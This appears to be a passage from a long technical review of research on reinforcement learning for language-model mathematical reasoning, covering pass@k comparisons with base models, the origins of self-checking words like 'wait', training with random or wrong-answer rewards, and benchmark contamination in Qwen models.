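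Comparing which problems each model solved is more convincing. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

### Lucky guesses

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k is the wrong measure because it gives full credit for a right answer that follows bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Because there were too many solutions to check by hand, they used a model with 8 billion parameters to check each one several times.

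One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another group had trained with zero-RL. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the earlier experiments. When the reasoning was checked as well as the answer, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which the base model cannot have seen in training.

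Guessing is a serious problem at these sample sizes. Blind guessing would find most AIME answers within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192. Real models don't guess blindly, but a model whose wrong answers are more varied will be right by accident more often. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that training made their answers less varied. It measured this with entropy, which is zero when all of a model's answers agree and rises as they spread out. Over 32 samples per problem, entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 for the DAPO model. Some of the base models' lead at large k may therefore come from more varied guessing.

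This does not favor the trained models on every test. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, an easier contest, Wen and colleagues found little difference, because the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. Their judge also makes mistakes, and it must fail incomplete reasoning, so a base model may lose credit for skipping steps. On programming tests, which are hard to pass by luck, the starting models also overtook the trained ones when given enough attempts, although those starting models were not pure base models.

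Wen and colleagues also argue mathematically that rewarding only answers can still improve reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average advantage of a sound response under GRPO is proportional to (1 − p)(α − β), so training will favour sound reasoning as long as it is more likely to give the right answer. Yue and colleagues could accept this argument, because it explains how training makes sound reasoning more common in a model that already produces some.

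### Problems gained and lost

Total coverage can stay level while the individual problems change, so Wu and colleagues recorded which problems each model solved, using up to 16,384 samples on some tasks. They compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small Nvidia model with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, with its starting model. Both solved 2,388 problems, and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. All eight trained models they examined lost more problems than they gained, although the largest barely changed. One with 14 billion parameters gained 16 problems and lost 23 out of nearly 3,000.

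Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, a test with 8,192 samples has only a 63% chance of including a success, so two tests of the same unchanged model would give different results for that problem nearly half the time. But chance should produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it is unlikely to explain a split of 175 to 48. It could more easily account for part of the 48. A bigger limitation is that ProRL's starting model had already been distilled from R1, so these counts are weak evidence about a base model trained only on ordinary text.

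In the same study, the effect of training varied between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of problems on the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% by 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model went from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the starting model rose from 4% to 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts, so training sometimes makes problems solvable in a practical number of attempts.

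In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues explain why coverage tends to fall. Reinforcement learning typically makes 8 or 16 attempts at each problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model tries. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

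In the same experiment, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. A fall in the total therefore does not prove that a model learned nothing. When the team trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Still, 256 failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 1%, so the base model might have solved some of the newly solvable problems with a few hundred more tries.

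Less random output explains only a small part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's, the model recovered only a little of the missing coverage.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) goes further, arguing that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the base model already produces. That is true of a single problem considered alone, but practice on easier problems may still enable the model to solve harder ones.

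### Larger models and other families

Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters and their own training run lasted 450 steps, both far smaller than R1-Zero's. They also relied heavily on Qwen models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to ten base models from several developers, using only about 8,000 problems for each. Their result with Mistral-Small-24B was different. After 100 rounds of training, the model's pass@1 was higher than the base model's pass@8. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model at up to 128 attempts.

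Zeng and colleagues conclude that training does more than rerank the answers a model would already give. Their results are good evidence that the crossing point varies between models, but 128 samples are too few to tell whether the Mistral curves ever cross. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples on the same two contests. The Qwen base models may also have had a head start, since Zeng and colleagues note that Alibaba trained them on large amounts of synthetic data and that they could follow instructions from the outset.

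In *Ring-Zero*, the largest test so far, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter base model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a short phase of discovery followed by a long phase of sharpening. If they are right, the pattern in small models, where coverage stays flat or falls, does not simply carry over to large ones.

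The early rise may not reflect new reasoning. A base model has to learn the required answer format at the start of training, and Tang and colleagues also raised the maximum response length in stages from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Either change could turn failures into successes by itself. They also describe the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which sounds more like drawing on latent ability than learning something new.

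Other work from 2026 does not settle the matter. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary training sometimes raised pass@256 and sometimes lowered it, lowering it slightly on average, while training in stages of difficulty did better. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning shrinks between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes sampling more efficient in larger models. However, comparing the two training methods doesn't directly measure what the base model could do.

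### How much depends on the prompt

All of these comparisons need a score for the base model, and that score can change greatly with the wording around the question. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with four prompts. They always took the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the scores.

| Prompt | Average over five benchmarks | MATH-500 |
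|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen's own template | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| The question alone | 38.2% | 69.0% |

The model's parameters were the same in every row. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question look more like its training text than a question in DeepSeek's template.

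Suppose reinforcement learning then raises this model's average score to 50%. The gain would be 50 points measured from its starting score with DeepSeek's template, but 12 points measured from its score with the bare question. The other 38 points are recovery from a bad prompt, and deleting the template would have recovered them without any training. Liu and colleagues also saw this in their training experiments, where an unsuitable template destroyed ability that reinforcement learning later rebuilt. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% might include some of the same effect, since its starting score also depends on a template.

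Marking rules also affect how well a base model scores. In their work on overtraining, Chen and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the model's output, and the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They suggest that part of what a short run of reinforcement learning teaches is how to present answers in the form the marking program accepts.

Yue and colleagues tested both models with the prompt used in the trained model's training. The base model overtook the trained model without having been trained on that prompt, which makes the crossing curves more impressive. But where a trained model keeps its lead, as Mistral-Small-24B did, part of the reason could be that the prompt suited the base model badly.

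### Correct answers that nobody can pick out

It seems odd to call one success in 500 attempts an ability if the user can't tell which attempt is right. Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k does not measure practical value.

A base model's rare correct answers are more useful on tasks where answers are easy to check. Anyone can check a proposed graph colouring by looking for neighbouring points with the same colour, so a model that needs 2,048 attempts is still usable if computing is cheap. An AIME answer is a number, and checking it is about as hard as solving the problem, so the rare correct answers are worth little without some way to select them, such as the sampling methods that need no answer key. Reinforcement learning has the answer key, so it can use successes that a user would never find. Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to what training has to work with, even though it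 is a poor guide to what a base model can do for someone today.

### Open models and closed ones

There is good evidence that open base models of up to about 32 billion parameters can already produce correct solutions to most of the competition mathematics problems that their trained versions solve. They usually need between a few attempts and a few thousand. The evidence is weakest for the hardest AIME problems, where correct guesses inflate the number of problems counted as solved, and the trained models do better when the reasoning is checked.

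Sampling cannot establish Yue and colleagues' broader claim that all of the trained model's reasoning paths are already in the base model. The exceptions also suggest that whether it holds depends on the task. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and says that training sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

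Outsiders cannot check any of this for o1 or the closed frontier models of 2026, because their developers have not released the base models. Results from open models are an unreliable substitute, because the trillion-parameter run looks different from the small ones.

For the newest models, finding that a base model overtakes its trained version on the usual tests after many attempts would not be very informative. Tang and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 98.3% on AIME 2026 with a single attempt, so no base model could beat it by more than 1.7 points. It would be more useful to know how many attempts its base model needs to reach the same score, but only OpenAI can measure this.

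## Tracing where self-checking comes from

The sampling studies test whether a base model can reach the right answer, not how it gets there. R1-Zero became famous because DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had led the model to notice and correct its own mistakes, citing the "aha moment" and a count of words like "wait" as evidence. Several groups have since found the same behavior in models that had no reinforcement learning, though it usually didn't occur very often.

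People arguing about where self-checking comes from tend to conflate three things: writing a word such as "wait", going back to test or change an earlier step, and getting more correct answers by going back. A model can write "wait" and then carry on without checking anything, or try a second method without announcing it. A revision can also replace a correct step with a wrong one.

### Self-checking in base models

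Liu and colleagues gave V3-Base 500 MATH problems in DeepSeek's template and sampled eight responses per problem at each of ten levels of randomness. They counted a response as self-reflection only if it contained at least one of 15 phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", and GPT-4o-mini also classified it as self-reflection. Each method made mistakes on its own. For example, the phrase list flagged a response that was only searching through values of k and used "check again" to introduce the next attempt. The team left "wait" off the list because it caused too many false alarms.

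V3-Base still produced what the team calls a decent amount of self-reflection. In one example, about Pascal's triangle, it writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In another, it writes "Aha!" to introduce an idea for using a trigonometric identity, not to correct a mistake. R1-Zero produced self-reflection more often on the same problems, so reinforcement learning increased a behaviour the base model already had.

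A much smaller base model reflects far less. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers on MATH-500, or roughly three in 500. In the paper's example, the model is asked for the first term of a sequence, reconsiders its approach at step eight, and still gets the wrong answer, 2 instead of 504.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to separate the habit of reflecting from skill at mathematics. They took solutions by a version of the model distilled from R1, cut each one off just before it wrote "wait", and had the base model continue. The base model now reflected in 18.6% of cases, a large increase for a method that changes no parameters, while the distilled model does so almost every time. However, the solutions were written in the chatty, doubtful style of R1's reasoning, and a base model is trained to continue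 text in the style it is given. The result is therefore good evidence that the model had learned this style, but weaker evidence that it had detected an error.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a study by the company Essential AI, tests the behaviour more directly. The team took correct worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, and used other models to insert small errors that led to a wrong answer. It then added the word "Wait," and had a base model continue, to see whether the model would still reach the right answer. A harder version used the model's own failed attempts instead of the altered solutions.

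The team repeated this on 40 snapshots of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, saved at different points in the pretraining of three model sizes. Testing each snapshot on six sets of problems gave 240 combinations. The model recovered at least once from somebody else's error in 231 of these combinations, and from its own in 154. Recovery improved with more pretraining, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the computing power used averaged 0.76.

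"At least once" is a low bar when one of the sets contains 9,070 doctored problems. The study also counts every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error. A model could get full credit by ignoring the flawed solution and solving the problem afresh, so some of the improvement must come from models getting better at the problems. The team also used DeepSeek-V3 to identify outputs that openly acknowledged the mistake, and these became more common with pretraining too. The harder version used only questions that every snapshot of a given size had got wrong, so its recoveries are more impressive, although a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck.

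The experimenters supplied the word "Wait," themselves. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model could recover from errors when prompted this way, but it rarely writes the word on its own. A later study found that it does so about once in every 6,000 tokens.

### Following one word through training

That later study is the most thorough attempt to find out where the vocabulary comes from. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted "wait" in the MATH-500 solutions of 120 models and compared these models with their base models where available. They treated a model as lacking the word if it appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

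They found 18 usable zero-RL runs that started from base models lacking the word. In 17 of them, the trained model also lacked it. The paper reports a median accuracy gain of 42.9 percentage points. Its per-run scores give that median for those 17 runs and about 41.4 for all 18, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

| Model | Training after the base model | MATH-500, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
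|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL on Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on R1's outputs, from Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8%, 89.5% | under 0.01, 3.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | zero-RL | 16.9%, 76.0% | under 0.01, 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | zero-RL | 21.4%, 75.8% | 0, under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | zero-RL on Qwen3-4B | 71.2%, 79.0% | under 0.01, 0.29 |
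| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | zero-RL | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |

Some of these gains are recovery from a bad prompt. Qwen2.5-7B appears in three of the runs and starts at 13.2%, 48.2% or 61.6%, depending on the template. The final scores don't have this problem. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B got 91.4% of the problems right and wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens.

The models in the first two rows of the table start from the same base model and end with similar scores. The one fine-tuned on R1's written solutions uses the word about once every 300 tokens. Elsewhere, 13 of 14 models whose base lacked the word began using it after fine-tuning on written reasoning. The exception tends to begin its sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

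In Olmo 3, the word "wait" became common even earlier, during mid-training, when the developers added written-out reasoning. They have released snapshots from each stage of training, so Kou and colleagues could date the change in the 7-billion-parameter version. "Wait" appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of the main pretraining stage and 4.03 times after mid-training. A panel of annotators checked 27 uses from each stage and judged two of the earlier ones and 15 of the later ones to be reflective. Scaling the rates by those proportions lowers both but makes the rise steeper, from roughly 0.003 to 2.2 per 1,000 tokens. The samples are tiny, and the comparison does not identify which documents caused the change.

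During the developers' zero-RL run, the word's rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17 and ended at about 12. This increase depended on the training recipe, so it does not show that reinforcement learning in general teaches the model to doubt itself. Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same base model, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. After 400 steps, the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, compared with a rise to 1.58 times at the same step in the developers' run.

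They also trained a model that lacked the word to use it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,", after which it used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear once in three million tokens. Responses also became much shorter, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had exceeded the length limit and received no reward. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a longer limit, and the word still disappeared. Reinforcement learning evidently favours whatever appears more often in successful attempts, rather than "wait" in general, and here the word seems to have been useless.

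The one exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it about once in 3,400, mostly to introduce real self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, because Alibaba increased the share of reasoning and synthetic text in one stage of Qwen3's pretraining. In their own zero-RL run from the same base, the model ended up writing it only about once in 33,000 tokens, so the training recipe mattered here too. General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B improved by 7.8 points, one of the smallest gains among the runs.

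The most natural interpretation of R1-Zero is that V3-Base already used "wait" occasionally and DeepSeek's recipe happened to make the word more frequent. But Kou and colleagues did not measure V3-Base. Their largest zero-RL run used a 32-billion-parameter model, and 17 of the 18 runs started from Qwen models. A much larger model, or one trained for 10,400 steps, could still start using a word that its base never used.

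A more basic limitation is that counting one word misses checking that uses other words or none. Kou and colleagues looked for substitutes such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", and found that none had replaced that word. In their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, nearly all the sentence openings they had classed as possible signs of revision were "however", which can introduce a correction or just continue the argument. The study shows that reinforcement learning seldom introduces this vocabulary, but not how often the 17 models checked their work.

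### Whether "wait" responds to a real mistake

Kou and colleagues have a better test of behaviour. They took the opening steps of a solution, made a second copy with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue both. They recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

The Olmo 3 base model did so after 47.1% of the errors and after 19.9% of the error-free openings. By the end of the developers' zero-RL run, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish signals from noise, combines the two rates as

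d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 would mean that the word was equally likely whether or not there was an error. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29 during the run.

This is the best support for DeepSeek's claim in any of these studies. Reinforcement learning made the model better at flagging mistakes, as well as more likely to say "wait" in general. But the base model already flagged nearly half of the mistakes, the evidence comes from a single training run, and all the planted errors were in arithmetic. In the versions of Olmo 3 that received reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, the ability to tell errors from correct steps changed much less, and it fell slightly in the 32-billion-parameter version.

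Whether the model then fixes the mistake is harder to measure. Annotators with doctoral-level training read 60 of Olmo 3's sentences and identified which ones revised earlier work. With the sample weighted to represent the whole output, revisions rose from 1.3% of sentences in the base model to 15.9% late in the run, with a very wide margin of error. One language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it mislabelled much of the base model's ordinary text as revision. A second language model's labels roughly matched the annotators'. The failure matters beyond this study because much of the literature on self-checking relies on language models to label behaviour, including the work by Liu and colleagues, who at least required the labels to agree with a list of phrases.

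### What a base model needs in order to improve

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens checking that models already do, models that rarely check should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs very little mathematical knowledge but rewards trying something, seeing that it fails and trying something else.

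Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, starting from similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses suddenly became longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%.

The team then used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviours in the models' outputs: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen's base model showed all four more often than Llama's. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed them more often than the small one but still rarely abandoned an approach, so size alone did not produce that behaviour.

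Comparing two models can't show that these behaviours caused the difference, since Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. The team therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, briefly fine-tuned Llama on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen. When the training solutions instead contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35%, so longer output alone doesn't explain the improvement.

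Llama improved just as much when the team used only solutions that ended in a wrong answer. These examples could not have taught it the answers, so they apparently taught it how to search. A failed Countdown attempt can still contain plenty of correct arithmetic and sensible changes of direction, but the result is hard to explain unless much of the improvement came from the pattern of checking and retrying. During reinforcement learning, Llama then checked and backtracked more and used the other two behaviours less, which suits a game that one can win by trying combinations.

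In a final experiment, the team found that the same behaviours were infrequent in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They selected pages that contained the behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. This was enough for Llama to match Qwen after reinforcement learning. Llama improved little when the pages were rewritten in the same way but lacked the behaviours. This control makes it unlikely that Llama was just absorbing the larger Qwen model's style or learning from the extra mathematics.

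Gandhi and colleagues conclude that these behaviours must be present for reinforcement learning to work well. The evidence is strong for these two small models on Countdown, but weaker for a general rule. R1-Zero trained for about 40 times as many steps, and a behaviour that almost never appears in 250 steps might appear often enough in 10,000 to be reinforced. The experiments also don't reveal a latent ability in Llama, because it learned by imitating examples from Claude, which is distillation on a small scale.

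The Qwen results help explain how so many of the runs Kou and colleagues studied could succeed without "wait". Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen first checked its work with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it dropped the remarks and tried one combination after another until one worked, so a count of phrases would have shown a decline in self-checking.

### Whether reflecting leads to better answers

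Liu and colleagues looked for a link between reflection and accuracy in R1-Zero. They selected MATH questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, drew 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

Reflection may still be useful. R1-Zero solves most MATH problems, and on an easy question both groups may be right every time, which counts as no improvement. A model may also reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly, so reflection could rescue some attempts even if the responses containing it are less accurate on average. Liu and colleagues add that reflection might help during training by leading the model to explore more, which their comparison would not detect.

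Models reflect more on some attempts than on others, so comparing attempts doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing how much a model reflects. They compared its internal activity just before it wrote "wait" with its activity at similar points where it did not, then added or subtracted the average difference while the model was working. Strengthening this signal improved accuracy by up to 12% on their benchmarks. Weakening it shortened responses by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. Some reflection therefore helps, at least in the small models they tested, but much of it seems unnecessary. The signal they altered may also affect more than reflection.

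### OpenAI's answers in the training text

All of this traces self-checking to the training text, and other models wrote some of that text. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. It says that it did not deliberately add any such material, but that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. If so, R1-Zero's reasoning could partly be copied, indirectly, from OpenAI's models.

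If DeepSeek is right that V3-Base's training text ends two months before o1's release, the chatbot answers in that text must have come from earlier models such as GPT-4, which typically gave tidy step-by-step solutions. Those solutions could well have improved V3-Base's mathematics, but they are a less likely source of "wait". Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on ordinary chatbots that lacked the word and found fewer than 0.01 uses per 1,000 tokens at all eight points they checked.

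DeepSeek answered the worry with its zero-RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B. That base model is older than o1, so the run's high AIME score could not have depended on o1's outputs. The run doesn't rule out influence from earlier chatbots, whose answers had been spreading across the web for well over a year by then. A higher AIME score also doesn't show that the model had learned to check itself. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the next generation of the same family, improved greatly in Kou and colleagues' run but by the end never wrote "wait".

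Gandhi and colleagues' experiments also suggest why the Qwen2-Math-7B run succeeded when DeepSeek's attempt with another 7-billion-parameter model did not. Their two models were the same size and received the same reinforcement learning, and training on a small amount of additional text closed the gap between them. Qwen2-Math-7B's specialised mathematics training may have given it similar habits, but this is an inference, because DeepSeek did not publish the other model's outputs or say what text it was trained on.

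A cleaner test for contamination would be to apply zero-RL to a base model trained only on text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If that model also learned to catch its mistakes, the behavior could only have come from human writing or the reinforcement learning.

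## Training experiments that change the base model, the reward or the length of training

Changing one part of the training and repeating the run shows directly how that part affects the result, whereas comparing the model only before and after training does not. DeepSeek published no such experiment for V3-Base, but other researchers have varied the reward, the base model and the order of the problems using smaller models.

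### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning teaches a model mathematics, it should matter whether the rewards go to correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the rule for awarding a point between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a point | Change on MATH-500, in points |
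|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | matching the true answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | matching the base model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | matching a common answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | putting anything inside the answer box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random produced almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

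The team repeated the experiment on eight other models. Wrong-answer rewards also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but the useless rewards nearly always failed to improve Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's Olmo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. The two Olmo models improved substantially only when the rewards were correct.

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers can still reinforce mostly sound reasoning, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones. The model also has to finish its work and present an answer to earn the reward. Neither explanation applies to rewards assigned by coin toss, which go to good and bad responses equally often.

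### How a coin toss can train a model

The team traces the effect of random rewards to a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. The algorithm compares a token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the response, and it ignores further changes once the ratio passes a set limit. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token that started at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, but it reaches the limit at 72% if it falls. A token that started at 1% can reach the limit in both directions, at 1.2% and 0.8%. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but for tokens that were already very likely, the limit blocks only the downward pushes, so over many updates the model does more of what it already tended to do.

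To check this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the improvement within 650 steps, although repeat runs without clipping sometimes improved or declined by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's output is, rather than extracting information from the rewards.

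Reinforcing a model's usual approach helps only if that approach works well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually wrote Python, and about 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, although it could not run the code. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the program's output to 15 decimal places, and correctly converted the result to 3√13. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Most of the useless rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% within 15 training steps, and random rewards eventually raised it to 95.6%.

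Shao and colleagues got much of the same improvement without training by forcing each response to begin "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama had no comparable skill. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but was less accurate when it did so. Nearly all of its improvement with training came from problems where it stopped writing code.

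Code explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the format reward no longer raised MATH-500 scores, but the wrong-answer reward raised them as much as before. The researchers suspect that other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition, also became more common.

A poor starting prompt accounts for much of the remaining gain. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the same model scored 69.0% on MATH-500 before this training when given a better prompt, which contained only the question. Training with random rewards brought the score to 70.8%, a gain of about two points, and training with correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, a gain of nearly ten, though the test settings differed slightly. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by the same team, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4% over the default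 prompt.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work and took the results as support for the idea that reinforcement learning brings out latent abilities. The February 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation, and its abstract says that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Both descriptions are fair, since the model became much more likely to answer correctly without learning any mathematics.

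The result is also consistent with the model learning from correct rewards. When trained with them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code and then gradually less, as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. The useless rewards did not produce this later decline in code.

### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Another explanation is that the model had memorised the problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

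When given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. The rest of the question can't be worked out from its opening, so the training text must have contained a copy of the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B couldn't complete the wording of any LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the model's own release, and it answered 2% of them correctly. It completed 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025.

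Wu, Zhang and colleagues then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so no model could have seen them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, rewarding correct answers steadily improved it beyond the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that useless rewards had helped on MATH-500 by prompting the model to retrieve memorised answers.

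The evidence for leakage is very strong, but leakage may not explain the whole effect. Evaluating a long expression is a different task from solving a word problem. If random rewards work by making the model's usual method more common, they will fail wherever that method is no better than the alternatives, even if nothing has leaked. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems as a different story, so its skill may depend on recognising a familiar type of question.

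*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and identifies particular layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall. But the study treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes much of what the study sets out to show, because a model that had found a better method would produce the same pattern.

Both explanations apply mainly to Qwen, which matters more for the wider debate than which one is right. Much of the evidence from open models about reinforcement learning comes from the Qwen family, including most of the pass@k comparisons and the study of the word "wait". A new training method that raises Qwen's score on an old benchmark may be no more effective than training with random rewards.

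### The same training on a better-prepared base

Because Llama responds poorly to reinforcement learning, researchers can use it to test whether improving the base model makes the same training more effective. Liu and colleagues applied zero-RL to Llama-3.2-3B and got only a minimal gain. The same reinforcement learning produced much larger gains in two other versions of the model. One had been further pretrained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and the other had also been trained on questions joined to their answers.

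When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was given a prompt that suited it, training on simple school-level word problems nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder tests, a larger gain than it got from training on competition problems. Problems this easy can't have taught it competition mathematics. With a prompt that suited it badly, the model needed a broad set of training questions to reach a similar score, apparently because it had more to relearn.

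*OctoThinker*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), is a larger study of the same Llama model. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Llama began giving an empty answer box immediately and then repeating itself until it reached the length limit. Qwen2.5-3B's solutions grew steadily longer and more coherent under identical training. The team mid-trained Llama on up to 20 billion tokens from various data mixtures and repeated the reinforcement learning on each resulting model.

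The quality of the mathematical text mattered most. A collection called MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains, while FineMath brought only marginal ones and did not remove the empty-box habit. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found FineMath helpful. The two groups used different prompts, versions of the algorithm and amounts of extra training, any of which might explain the disagreement. Adding long worked reasoning to the mixture raised the final scores further but made the reinforcement learning less stable.

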